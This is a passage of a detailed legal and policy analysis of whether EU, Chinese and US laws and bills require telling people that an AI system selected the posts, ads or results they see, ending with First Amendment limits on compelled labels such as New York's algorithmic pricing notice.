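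Anyone can test this interpretation by complaining to the authority that enforces Article 50. For AI built into a very large platform, that authority is the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a complaint about TikTok's feed would go to the institution that wrote the guidelines. A court therefore seems more likely than the AI Office to change the interpretation.

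Even a successful challenge would only partly achieve the purpose of a selection label. The European Commission suggests the wording "You are interacting with an AI system", and considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases. People who saw that sentence above a video feed might think AI had made the videos. The platform probably couldn't avoid the notice by arguing that everyone knows feeds run on AI, because the exception for obvious cases requires "almost no doubt" and the audience includes children.

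Some feeds may still come under Article 50(1). If an app let people type "fewer arguments, more museums" and its AI replied to confirm the change, that exchange would need a notice because it would be a conversation, but the posts shown afterward would not need one.

### Choosing content and making content

The European Commission excludes from Article 50(2) output that merely reproduces or arranges existing material. Its examples are music playlists and other recommender systems that "only select or rank existing content". The exclusion follows closely from the article's text, which is about synthetic content, because X's system does not change the museum's photo by ranking it.

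The exclusion stops applying when the system alters the content it ranks. If a platform's AI writes a summary of a long discussion and places it above the posts, the provider has to mark the summary in machine-readable form, but doesn't have to mark the order of the posts.

Spreading AI-made content doesn't trigger these duties either, because the Commission doesn't treat a platform as a deployer if it only passes on what others have made. Under Article 50, recommending a fake video to a million people creates no duty to label the video or to disclose how it reached them. The Commission strongly encourages platforms that pass on content to preserve existing marks and labels, and other laws may require more of them.

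An idea in Article 50(4) might suit a selection label better. Organizations that publish AI-written text about matters such as politics or health have to label it, unless a human has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. For example, a news app has to label an AI-written summary of a town council's decision if no editor checks it. But if the app's AI picks one of forty human-written articles about the decision and puts it at the top for a particular reader, the app doesn't have to label that choice, even if no editor checked it.

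The Act's distinction between writing and selecting content is a little odd because EU media law treats selection as part of an editor's job. The European Media Freedom Act, which the Commission quotes in the guidelines, defines editorial responsibility as effective control over both the selection of programs or press publications and their organization. There is still a case for the distinction. An unchecked summary can misreport a council's decision. An unchecked ranking of accurate articles can leave the reader with a lopsided picture without containing a false statement, and that is harder to define in a law about deception.

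Article 50(3) would apply to a recommender system only in unusual cases. An app that used the phone's camera to judge from people's faces whether they were bored would have to tell them it was doing so. An app that guessed the same thing from how quickly they swiped probably wouldn't, because the definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data. The same goes for an ad system that worked out from someone's browsing when she felt worst about her body. Where the duty applies, the notice only has to state that the system is operating and doesn't have to include the reasons.

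### On screen for a chatbot, in the terms for a feed

A platform that offers both a chatbot and a feed has to follow two standards for where it puts its notices. For the chatbot, the European Commission considers a disclosure insufficient if it appears only in the terms and conditions. Elsewhere in its guidelines, the Commission notes that users often don't read terms of use. But for feeds, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters in their terms and conditions.

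The AI Act and the Digital Services Act don't contradict each other. The Commission can't change the Digital Services Act through guidelines on the AI Act, and it describes the two sets of duties as complementary, with different scopes and purposes. The difference also has a practical reason, since "You are interacting with an AI system" is seven words long, while explaining what a feed gives weight to, and why, takes several paragraphs.

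That is a good reason to keep the full explanation off the screen, but not to leave out a short on-screen notice. For chatbots, the Commission allows the terms to complement an on-screen notice but not to replace it. If people don't read a chatbot's terms, they are unlikely to read the terms for a feed.

A notice on the screen can still be inadequate. For a site with a variety of services, the Commission rejects "Services on this website use AI" because it doesn't refer to particular outputs or interactions. It also rejects statements that name a technology without explaining what the system does for the user, such as "this system uses LLMs" (the models behind chatbots).

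Many notices a platform might want to put on a feed would fail these standards. "We use AI to improve your experience" could refer to ranking, translation or spam removal. "An AI system picked these posts based on what you've watched" is about as short and describes what happened.

The Commission also wants notices to be proportionate, partly so that people don't get used to them and stop noticing them ("banner blindness"). Selection labels would have this problem in a "For You" feed, where AI chooses every post. Every post would need a label, so the labels wouldn't help anyone tell the posts apart.

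For chatbots, the Commission's solution is one prominent notice at the start, with reminders in riskier situations, including systems that deal with children and sensitive or immersive settings where users risk "addiction-like behaviours". A similar approach for feeds might mean one sentence when the feed opens and another after an hour of scrolling, with no label on individual posts.

### Parliament's attempt to class feeds as high-risk

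In 2023 the European Parliament tried to add feeds to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Systems on this list, such as certain systems for hiring people, must meet much heavier requirements than those in Article 50. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* (2023), the compromise text that members approved on 11 May added the recommender systems of very large platforms to the list.

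The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Parliament listed the recommender systems of major social media platforms among the high-risk uses. This entry comes directly after one on AI systems intended to influence elections, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023).

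The entry on elections remained after negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states. But negotiators rejected the entry on recommender systems, according to MLex's *EU's AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*, and the final list doesn't mention these systems.

Lawmakers may well have thought that the Digital Services Act's rules for feeds were enough. The AI Act's preamble notes that AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines are already subject to the Digital Services Act's risk-management rules. Platforms that follow those rules are presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover.

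The deleted entry might have given people something close to a selection label. Article 26(11) of the final Act requires deployers of high-risk systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, to tell those people that they are subject to such a system. If the entry had survived, platforms might have had to tell users that a high-risk AI system was ranking their feeds, depending on whether ranking posts counts as a decision about the reader. That could have been argued either way, because X's system scores posts, but each score is a prediction about a particular person. The notice would probably have described the feed in general, without explaining why any one post was shown.

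### What the rest of the Act might still cover

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI even if a company discloses them. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

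An ordinary feed would rarely meet all of these conditions. Ranking posts by predicted replies may keep people scrolling longer than they intended, but an authority would have to show both a prohibited technique and significant harm. The crash-diet ad is a harder case. If a delivery system learned to show it to people when they felt worst about their bodies, the second ban wouldn't protect most adults, since feeling unattractive isn't one of the vulnerabilities it names. It might protect a 14-year-old, since age is one of them. For adults, an authority would have to rely on the first ban and argue that the timing was purposefully manipulative, which is difficult if the system learned it from past clicks.

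Job ads could bring some recommender systems back onto the high-risk list. The list includes AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job ads. Such a rule might be expected to address gender gaps like those Ali and colleagues found in Facebook's delivery of job ads. But Meta could argue that it built its system to deliver all kinds of ads, not for recruitment.

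That argument won't need an answer for some time, because the high-risk requirements are being postponed. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports that negotiators agreed to the delay in May 2026, with 2 December 2027 as one of the new dates. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the adopted regulation includes deferred dates.

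The list also covers access to self-employment, and MLex reports that this could bring recommender systems back within the Act's scope. The argument would presumably be that people who make a living from their videos depend on how a platform ranks those videos. If it succeeded, the creator whose income was at stake would most naturally be the person entitled to a notice under Article 26(11). The platform might then have to tell a cooking teacher, but not her viewers, that AI ranks her videos.

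## Which laws do require telling people that AI made the choice?

EU law's closest equivalent to a selection label applies only to political ads. Article 19(1)(c) of *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives people who receive certain online political ads a right to learn "whether an artificial intelligence system has been used" to target or deliver them. China requires a broader but vaguer notice for recommender systems in general. No US federal law requires either kind of notice, though several bills would require something similar.

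### Political ads in the EU

Suppose the clinic that offers free blood-pressure checks also pays for an ad urging people to vote for hospital funding in a referendum. For its first ad, which is commercial, the platform has to disclose the main parameters but has no clear duty to mention AI. The second ad is political, because the clinic designed it to influence a vote. If the platform uses personal data to decide who sees it, the information that comes with the ad must cover:

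- the groups the ad is meant for, and the parameters that determined who received it
- the categories of personal data behind the choice
- the goals and logic of the targeting, and the reasons for choosing those parameters
- whether an AI system targeted or delivered the ad, with "meaningful information" on its use
- how long the ad runs and how many people receive it
- where to find the policy on how the organization uses these techniques.

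The regulation covers ad delivery as well as ad targeting. If the clinic asks only for adults in the city and the platform's AI picks a particular woman from among them, she must still be able to learn that AI was involved. One reason for including delivery, according to the preamble, is that its algorithms are opaque to individuals and their effects can differ from what the sponsor intended. Ali and colleagues found such unintended effects with job ads on Facebook.

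Article 19 doesn't define "meaningful information". "We used AI to deliver this ad" is probably too little, because the duty to disclose whether AI was used already covers that. "A model predicted that you were likely to click, based on the pages you follow" comes closer to meeting the requirement.

The duty falls on the controller, data protection law's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. For ad delivery, the controller will usually be the platform, but a campaign that uploads its own list of supporters may be a controller too. A controller that doesn't publish the ad itself must send the information to the publisher. If a publisher finds that required information is missing and can't get it promptly, it must withhold the ad or take it down.

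People get the information in two layers. A prominent label on the ad shows that it is political, who sponsored it, any vote it concerns, and whether it "has been subject to targeting or ad-delivery techniques". The label must stay on the ad when people share it. The details about AI belong in a longer transparency notice, which must be in plain language and easy to reach. The label may just show where to find that notice. So the woman can see from the label that someone or something selected the ad's audience, but she may have to open the notice to find out about the AI.

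These rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The Commission adopted templates for the labels and notices in July 2025. On 12 October 2026 it launched a pilot of a public repository of online political ads. The repository will record whether each ad used targeting or delivery techniques based on personal data.

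The AI notice in Article 19 is rarer than it sounds. It depends on the use of personal data, so it wouldn't apply if an AI system read a news article about hospitals and placed the clinic's ad beside it for every reader. Article 18 also allows political advertisers and platforms to use personal data in this way only if the person has explicitly consented to it specifically for political advertising. People who get the notice have therefore already agreed to this use of their data, and may be less surprised than most to learn that software chose the ad.

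### Why Google and Meta left

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop serving political ads in the EU before the regulation applied in full. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, which also covered ads on social issues. Both companies had stopped serving these ads in the EU by October 2025, so neither had to show the AI notice on them.

Google and Meta's withdrawal is weak evidence that the AI notice required by Article 19 is hard to provide, because either company might have left even without that requirement. Google objected to the broad definition of political advertising and the lack of reliable data on local elections. Meta objected in particular to the restrictions on targeting and delivery, which come from the consent rules in Article 18.

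The withdrawal does show how little the rule can reach. It still binds news sites, smaller platforms and anyone else who sells political ads online, but two of the largest sellers of online advertising no longer offer them in the EU. Politicians can also reach people without buying ads. The regulation excludes platforms that carry a message without charging for it, so a candidate can post a video on Instagram and hope that the recommender system spreads it. AI may then choose each viewer, much as it would have for an ad, and nobody has to tell them. (If the candidate pays an influencer to post the video, it counts as political advertising again.)

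### China's notice and off switch

China's rules cover unpaid content too. Four government agencies issued the Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions apply to services that use algorithms for purposes such as personalizing, ranking, filtering or generating content.

Article 16 of the official text requires a service to inform users in a conspicuous way that it provides algorithmic recommendations. The service must also publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings of those recommendations, but only has to do so in a "suitable" way. A short notice in the feed linking to a longer explanation would fit this wording. The text doesn't require a label on each item, and a notice could refer to algorithms without mentioning AI.

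The duty to publish purposes reveals a little about whose interest a choice serves. A video app would have to say something about what it is trying to achieve, but "to help you discover videos you enjoy" might be enough, even if the app also wants people to watch more ads.

Article 17 also requires services to offer either an option that isn't based on the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendation off. If someone turns it off, the service must stop algorithmic recommendation immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags about them that the system uses, such as "new parent" or "football fan". The EU's Article 38 requires an option not based on profiling only from the largest services and has no equivalent rule on tags.

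Large Chinese apps including WeChat, Taobao and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, added switches around the time the rules took effect. This was compliance at least in form, but the apps generally put the switches in a settings menu, so it's debatable how convenient they are. Researchers have studied whether people use them on Douyin. In November 2024, regulators began a campaign against problems with platforms' algorithms, including feeds that keep showing people more of the same, so they evidently didn't think the 2022 rules had solved everything. Fines for breaking Articles 16 and 17 are at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is small for companies of this size, though regulators can also suspend a service's updates.

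### Paid search results in the US

The long-standing US disclosure standard for search results concerns payment. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told search engines in 2002 that they should clearly distinguish paid results from unpaid ones, and repeated this in letters in 2013 after finding that the distinction had become harder to see. The letters are guidance based on the general federal ban on deceptive business practices, and they don't create new law.

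The reasoning is that people expect a search engine to rank unpaid results by relevance. If a shoe shop secretly pays to appear first, someone searching for running shoes will think it ranks first because it is a good match. A label such as "Ad" corrects that mistake.

This reasoning is harder to apply to a selection label, since hardly anyone thinks a person at the search engine ordered the results. Some people may believe that everyone who types the same words gets the same list, which can be false. To treat silence about personalization as deceptive, the FTC would need evidence that many people hold this belief and that it affects what they do. The 2002 and 2013 letters don't treat such silence as deceptive.

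### What Congress is considering

The proposal that comes closest to a selection label for US adults is in S. 1748, the Kids Online Safety Act, which has a separate title on "filter bubbles" that isn't limited to minors. Under the version in the U.S. Senate's *KOSA 2025* (2025), a platform would have to notify users that it "uses an opaque algorithm that uses user-specific data" to select what they see. The notice would have to be clear and conspicuous and appear the first time someone interacts with such an algorithm, but platforms could show it just once and let people dismiss it.

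The bill calls an algorithm "opaque" if it ranks content using data about the user that the user didn't expressly provide for that purpose, such as browsing history or inferred interests. X's "For You" feed would count, even though X has published the code, because it ranks posts partly by what the user has liked before. A list of recent posts from accounts the user follows wouldn't count, because the bill treats following an account as an express request. An AI system that picked the same ten posts for everyone wouldn't count either. Personalization is what triggers the notice, which wouldn't have to mention AI.

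The bill would also make platforms disclose more in their terms and conditions than the EU's Article 27 does. Besides describing the main inputs and how it collects or infers personal data, a platform would have to list any quantities that its algorithm is designed to optimize, "such as time spent using a product", and say roughly how much each one matters. A video site that ranks by predicted viewing time would have to disclose that, but it wouldn't have to mention that longer viewing sells more ads. Platforms also wouldn't have to reveal trade secrets or confidential business information, so a company might argue that the quantities it optimizes are confidential.

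Platforms would also have to let people switch easily to a version without the opaque algorithm, and couldn't charge them extra for switching.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended S. 1748 by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The bill then went to the full Senate. The version approved on 5 August includes the filter-bubble provisions, according to *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (2026), from Senator John Thune's office, which describes them as applying to "large-scale" platforms. The 2025 text set no minimum size, so the amended version may cover fewer services.

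The *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (H.R. 6253), a 2025 U.S. House bill, would require a very similar notice, but only for users under 18 with an account. Its wording is plainer, and the notice would explain that the platform uses a "personalized recommendation system" to select the content the user sees.

H.R. 6253 would also make the non-personalized feed the default for minors. A 15-year-old would start with a feed that doesn't use inferences about her, and would see the notice when she first chose to switch to the personalized one. Under S. 1748, by contrast, most adults would see the notice when they opened a feed that was already personalized, and many would presumably dismiss it to get to the posts.

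Open States' *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (2025) records that a House subcommittee sent H.R. 6253 to the full Energy and Commerce Committee by voice vote on 11 December 2025. The House has since passed a larger package, the *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also called the KIDS Act or H.R. 7757. It would give users under 17 a prominent way to opt out of personalized recommendations. Platforms also couldn't make a personalized, algorithm-driven feed the default for minors, according to the *KIDS Act One Pager* from Representative Brett Guthrie's office.

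The package's section on kids' online safety includes these controls but no selection notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), platforms would have to tell minors about safeguards and parental tools, and provide labels and information on ads. A teenager might therefore learn that she can turn off personalized recommendations without being told plainly that a system picks her videos.

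The two chambers also disagree about a legal duty of care toward minors, which the Senate bill would impose on platforms and the House bill omits. Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a lead sponsor of S. 1748, called the House version "dead in the Senate". Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again, so the filter-bubble notice could fail because of the unrelated dispute over the duty of care.

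### State bills on how feeds work

Most of the state bills would require platforms to publish facts about their ranking systems, which is closer to X's release of its code than to a label. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) would require platforms to prominently list every algorithmic recommender system they use, describe each input and where its data comes from, and disclose the weights. Platforms would sort the weights into four groups by how much each contributes to the system's output.

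That last requirement is harder to apply than it looks, because a platform could produce very different lists depending on how it measured importance. In the weights that X published in August, a report counts for −234 and a like for 0.5, so a report seems to belong in the most important group and a like in the least important. Multiplying each weight by the average probability of that action reverses the order, because reports are over a thousand times rarer than likes and so contribute less than half as much to a typical score. The bill leaves such details to the state's commissioner of commerce.

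SF 4380 would also address whose interests a ranking serves. Platforms would have to disclose each year the objectives and performance metrics they use to judge the teams that design their recommender systems. If a company rewards a team for increasing the time people spend in the app, that is better evidence of the feed's purpose than a sentence in the terms of service about helping people discover things. The bill would also require systems that use personal data to serve "long-term user value" by default, meaning what people say they want on reflection, for example in surveys.

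The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026), SB 3454, is nearly identical, except that the attorney general would write the detailed rules. Both bills resemble a model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center at Georgetown University.

Alabama's HB 171 used part of the same model. It would have required platforms to disclose their algorithms, the inputs and the aggregated weights, and to honor users' stated preferences about what to recommend or block. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* called this the strongest proposal in the country, to the institute's knowledge, for making the workings of algorithms understandable. The Alabama Legislature's *HB171* combined these disclosures with age verification for "addictive feeds". LegiScan's *AL HB171* (2026) lists the bill as having died in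 a House committee.

These disclosures would mainly help researchers and reporters, who could compare platforms and check their claims. A user who sees the stranger's argumentative post on X would still have to find the list, work out which system ranked the post and guess how the inputs applied to her.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Digital Platform Transparency and Democratic Integrity Act* (2026), H 7954, has a simpler rule. Platforms with more than a million monthly users nationally would have to tell people in the state clearly whether content "is presented chronologically or through algorithmic ranking". They could use a short label at the top of a feed, such as "Ranked by an algorithm". But the bill doesn't specify where the statement must appear, so a platform might try to put it on a help page.

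H 7954 would separately require platforms to publish their main ranking factors and disclose whether payment, engagement or behavioral profiling affects what people see. People would learn whether payment can influence ranking on the platform, but not who paid or which posts benefited.

Legislators introduced the Minnesota, Illinois and Rhode Island bills in February and March 2026. All three legislatures are at the end of a two-year term, so any bill that doesn't pass before it ends must be reintroduced.

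A federal law could also limit what states may require. H.R. 6253 would block state laws that cover the same requirements, which could include much of the Minnesota and Illinois bills, at least for minors. S. 1748 would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and would expressly let states protect minors more strongly.

### Warnings and restrictions are different

Some state laws require a notice on social media feeds that doesn't disclose how posts are selected. A Minnesota law passed in 2025 requires platforms to show a mental health warning when people open them, starting 1 July 2026. California's warning law, which is aimed at minors and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires a warning when they first open a platform each day and further warnings after three hours of use. These warnings tell users that social media may harm their mental health, but not that a system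 selected the videos they see. The warnings would be the same if the feed were chronological.

Other laws restrict personalized feeds for minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, bars platforms from giving users under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term broadly covers feeds that rank or recommend content using data about the user or their device. In September 2025, the state's attorney general proposed detailed rules, mostly about how platforms should check ages and obtain consent. The restrictions take effect 180 days after the rules become final. The law's main purpose is to keep minors off such feeds. Parents asked for consent may learn something about how the feed works, but the law doesn't require platforms to notify adult users.

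New York has also passed a law requiring sellers to disclose when an algorithm set a price using the buyer's personal data. No comparable New York law covers an algorithm's choice of which posts to show.

The table compares the laws and bills on disclosing how content is selected. Only the EU regulation specifically requires telling people whether AI was used.

| Law or bill | What triggers the notice | What it must disclose | Where | Status |
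|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Online political ad targeted or delivered using personal data | Whether AI targeted or delivered the ad, with meaningful information on its use | With the ad, or in a notice that its label points to | In full application since 10 October 2025 |
| China's algorithmic recommendation provisions | Service uses algorithmic recommendation | That it does so, plus the basic principles, purposes and main workings | Conspicuous for the first part, "suitable" for the rest | In force since 1 March 2022 |
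| US S. 1748 (2025 text) | First use of an algorithm that relies on data the user didn't expressly provide | That an "opaque algorithm" uses user-specific data to select content | On the platform, once; details in the terms | Amended version approved in committee, 5 August 2026 |
| US H.R. 6253 | A minor's first use of a personalized recommendation system | That such a system selects the content the minor sees | On the platform; details in the terms | Sent to full House committee, 11 December 2025 |
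| Minnesota SF 4380 | Platform ranks items using personal data | Each system, its inputs and its grouped weights; yearly, the metrics for design teams | Prominently on the site or app for the systems | Introduced March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3454 | Same as Minnesota | Same as Minnesota | Same as Minnesota | Introduced 5 February 2026 |
| Rhode Island H 7954 | Platform has over a million monthly users nationally | Whether content is chronological or algorithmically ranked; the main ranking factors | Clearly disclosed to users, place unspecified | Introduced 27 February 2026 |
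| Alabama HB 171 | Social media platform uses algorithms to prioritize content | Each system, its inputs and aggregated weights | Public disclosure | Dead |

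## Can US governments force companies to display such a label?

US governments can probably require a selection label that states a plain fact about how a company chose what it shows, but they would have much more trouble requiring a warning. The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them, so companies would very likely challenge any pending feed bill that became law. The outcome would depend largely on which of three tests the court applied.

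### Three tests for compelled speech

| Test | When courts usually apply it | What the law must do to survive |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (lenient) | A business must give factual, uncontroversial information about what it offers | Relate reasonably to a legitimate government interest, without an unjustified or undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other rules on commercial speech, such as limits on advertising | Directly advance a substantial interest, and go no further than necessary |
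| Strict scrutiny | Rules on non-commercial speech that depend on its content, and rules that favor a viewpoint | Serve a compelling interest, and fit that interest narrowly |

The lenient test takes its name from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer. His ad promised that clients would owe no legal fees if they recovered nothing. They could still owe court costs, and the Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. It reasoned that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because the information is useful to buyers, so a business has only a minimal interest in withholding facts.

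The tests differ most in how much a government has to prove. Under *Zauderer*, a state doesn't need data showing that its notice helps anyone, at least in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have to show that the notice directly advances its goal, and experiments on what people learn from labels could decide the case. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny.

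Even the lenient test has limits. The Second Circuit has upheld calorie counts on menus and mercury labels on light bulbs, but in 1996 it blocked Vermont's label for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. The hormone had no discernible effect on the milk, and the court held that consumers' curiosity about how farmers produced it couldn't justify the label.

A platform could compare a selection label to the milk label, since the museum's photo is the same whether a model or an editor put it in the feed. But people open the app for the feed as a whole, and the model largely determines what is in it.

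### New York's notice on personalized prices

New York already requires a similar label for prices. Under its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, enacted in May 2025, a business whose algorithm sets a price using a customer's personal data must display this sentence at or near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

The law covers any data that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or device. If a shop's software offers 10% off to people who left shoes in their online cart, the shop must show the notice with the discounted price. Insurers and many financial firms are exempt, as are discounts for existing subscribers. Fines are at most $1,000 per violation, and the state's attorney general must first give the business a chance to comply.

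The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in July 2025, before the law took effect. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) called the sentence a "misleading and ominous warning". Its *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) argues that shoppers might wrongly think the shop had used sensitive data such as medical records when it had only looked at their cart, or that it had raised the price when it had offered them a discount. Several small businesses swore that they had never used customer data to raise a price.

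The retailers rely on a 2023 ruling about glyphosate, a weedkiller. California had required a warning that glyphosate was "known" to cause cancer. The chemical met the state's legal definition of "known" because one working group had classified it as probably carcinogenic, although most of the evidence suggested that it didn't cause cancer. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that ordinary readers wouldn't understand the word in that legal sense, so the warning wasn't purely factual.

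They also object that the words "was set by an algorithm" suggest that machines, not people, set prices. This objection applies at least as well to selection labels. The label "An AI system chose this post" is true of the stranger's argument on X, but it leaves out the employees who set the weights.

Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit on 8 October 2025. In his opinion, which the retailers attached to their brief, he applied *Zauderer* and gave four main reasons:

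- The notice is factual, because a business has to display it only when it is true. The retailers hadn't identified a word in it whose legal meaning conflicted with its ordinary one, as "known" did.
- The notice is uncontroversial. People may disagree about whether algorithmic pricing is good, but not about whether a particular shop uses it, and shops remain free to defend the practice.
- New York has a legitimate interest in informing shoppers about how a shop set a price, including that other people may see a different one. It doesn't have to be correcting a false statement.
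- The burden is small, since one sentence in any easily visible font leaves plenty of room on a web page.

On appeal, the state added that shops can explain which data they use. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) argues that few people would infer from the notice that a shop had used their Social Security number to price grilling tools.

One of the state's examples of harmful pricing is an example of selection. The brief describes Mac users paying more for hotel rooms than PC users. The 2012 BBC report it cites was about Orbitz, a travel site that steered Mac users toward costlier hotels. Orbitz denied charging them more for the same room. If that's true, New York's notice wouldn't have applied, but Mac users might have learned from a selection label that they were seeing a different list.

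Rakoff's reasoning seems most vulnerable where he called the retailers' predictions about shoppers speculative. He dismissed the case before any fact-finding, when a judge normally has to accept plausible factual claims. A survey could test whether shoppers misread the notice, and the retailers want the chance to present one. The appeals court could therefore send the case back for evidence without deciding that the notice is unconstitutional.

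The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues for strict scrutiny in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of the retailers. It says the notice makes businesses express the state's opinion that algorithmic pricing is suspect, and notes that the sponsor of a similar bill had called the practice "deceptive and unfair".

The Chamber also argues that *Zauderer* covers only the terms of a sale, which include the price but not how a business set it. This argument could be a bigger problem for selection labels, which disclose a process and often don't concern a sale at all. The state answers that price is the most important term of most purchases, but that doesn't help justify a label on a free feed.

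A better answer for feeds comes from *Volokh v. James*, a 2025 Second Circuit case about a New York law on social networks' content moderation policies. The court indicated that the state could make networks publish these policies so that users can make informed choices about where to spend their screen time. A one-sentence label about how a feed selects posts would serve much the same purpose. The court put off a final decision while it asked New York's highest court what the law required.

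In 2024, however, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court considered those reports non-commercial speech about contested subjects and applied strict scrutiny. A label such as "We rank posts by how likely you are to reply" is legally safer, because a platform can write it without taking a position on what counts as hate speech.

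The retailers have appealed to the Second Circuit (No. 25-2818). EPIC, a privacy group, announced in February 2026 that it had filed a brief supporting the state. The court doesn't appear to have ruled as of early December, so Rakoff's decision stands, but it doesn't bind other judges.

### When the algorithm's output is itself speech

A government might face a stricter test if a court decided that an algorithm's recommendations are the company's own speech. A New York judge treated software's output as the company's speech in *RealPage v. James* in September 2026.

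RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, New York's governor signed a law in October 2025 that bans landlords from using pricing algorithms to set residential rents. On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked a provision against setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that she held the recommendations to be commercial speech even though software generates them, and found that the provision would probably fail intermediate scrutiny.

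Caproni called the decision a "close call". She found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage has urged her not to, as Law360 reports in *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

The provision restricted how landlords could use RealPage's advice but didn't require any disclosure, so the ruling doesn't undermine Rakoff's. The ruling might even help a state defend a selection label, because *Zauderer* applies to factual notices about commercial offerings. If a shop's ranking of running shoes is commercial speech, a notice about that ranking fits *Zauderer*'s lenient test fairly well.

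A feed full of news and opinion is harder to classify. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform is expressing itself when it applies its own content rules to choose and order other people's posts, much as a newspaper editor does. But the Court said it was not ruling on feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that an algorithm may not express anything on the company's behalf if it only shows people what it predicts they will like. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether such feeds are expressive.

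X's "For You" feed relies on predicted reactions, so it resembles the kind of feed the Court set aside, but X could argue that the weights it gives them express its view of what a good conversation looks like. Platforms that make this argument would have to present the feed as their own editorial judgment, which is in tension with telling users that it simply reflects their interests.

A label might get the lenient test even if the feed is expressive. The Florida and Texas laws also required platforms to explain individual moderation decisions to affected users. Citing *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether those explanations would unduly burden the platforms' expression. An appeals court had earlier found Florida's version too burdensome, because platforms make millions of such decisions, while allowing most of the state's general disclosure rules. The Supreme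 Court set that ruling aside, but the appeals court's reasoning suggests that one sentence at the top of a feed would be easier to defend than a separate reason for each post.

### Three possible wordings

"Selected by an automated system" would be the hardest of the three to attack as misleading. It is true of nearly every feed, and it implies nothing about sensitive data or harm. But it may not tell people anything new. In 2018 the Supreme Court rejected a notice that California had required at some pregnancy centers, partly because the state hadn't shown that women didn't already know what it said. A platform could argue that everyone knows software fills their feed. The state would need a reason to think some people don't, although under *Zauderer* it might not need much evidence.

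"Selected by AI using your personal data" is more informative and closely resembles New York's price notice. If the Second Circuit agrees with Rakoff, this wording should have a good chance of being upheld in New York, particularly on ads, which are clearly commercial. The law could require the label only where it is true, which excludes search results that are the same for everyone.

The definition of AI could also cause trouble. New York's pricing law defines an algorithm as any automated process that follows a set of rules, which includes a program that gives 10% off to everyone who abandons a cart. Few people would call that program AI. If a state defined "AI" as broadly, it could run into the problem California had with "known".

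The retailers' complaint about the phrase "personal data" is also more persuasive for some ads than for those selling grilling tools. A woman who saw the phrase on the clinic's ad for blood-pressure checks might well think the clinic had seen her medical records, even if the platform had made its prediction from the videos she watches. "Selected by AI based on videos you've watched" would avoid the misunderstanding, but the platform would have to vary the text for each ad, which is more burdensome than using one fixed sentence.

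"This feed may be addictive" would probably not qualify for the lenient test. It makes a claim about health, and researchers disagree about whether heavy social media use is an addiction. The word "may" makes the claim harder to disprove but no less controversial. In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit refused to let Texas require pornography sites to warn that pornography may be addictive. The same month, it upheld graphic health warnings on cigarettes under *Zauderer*, but the evidence about smoking is far more settled.

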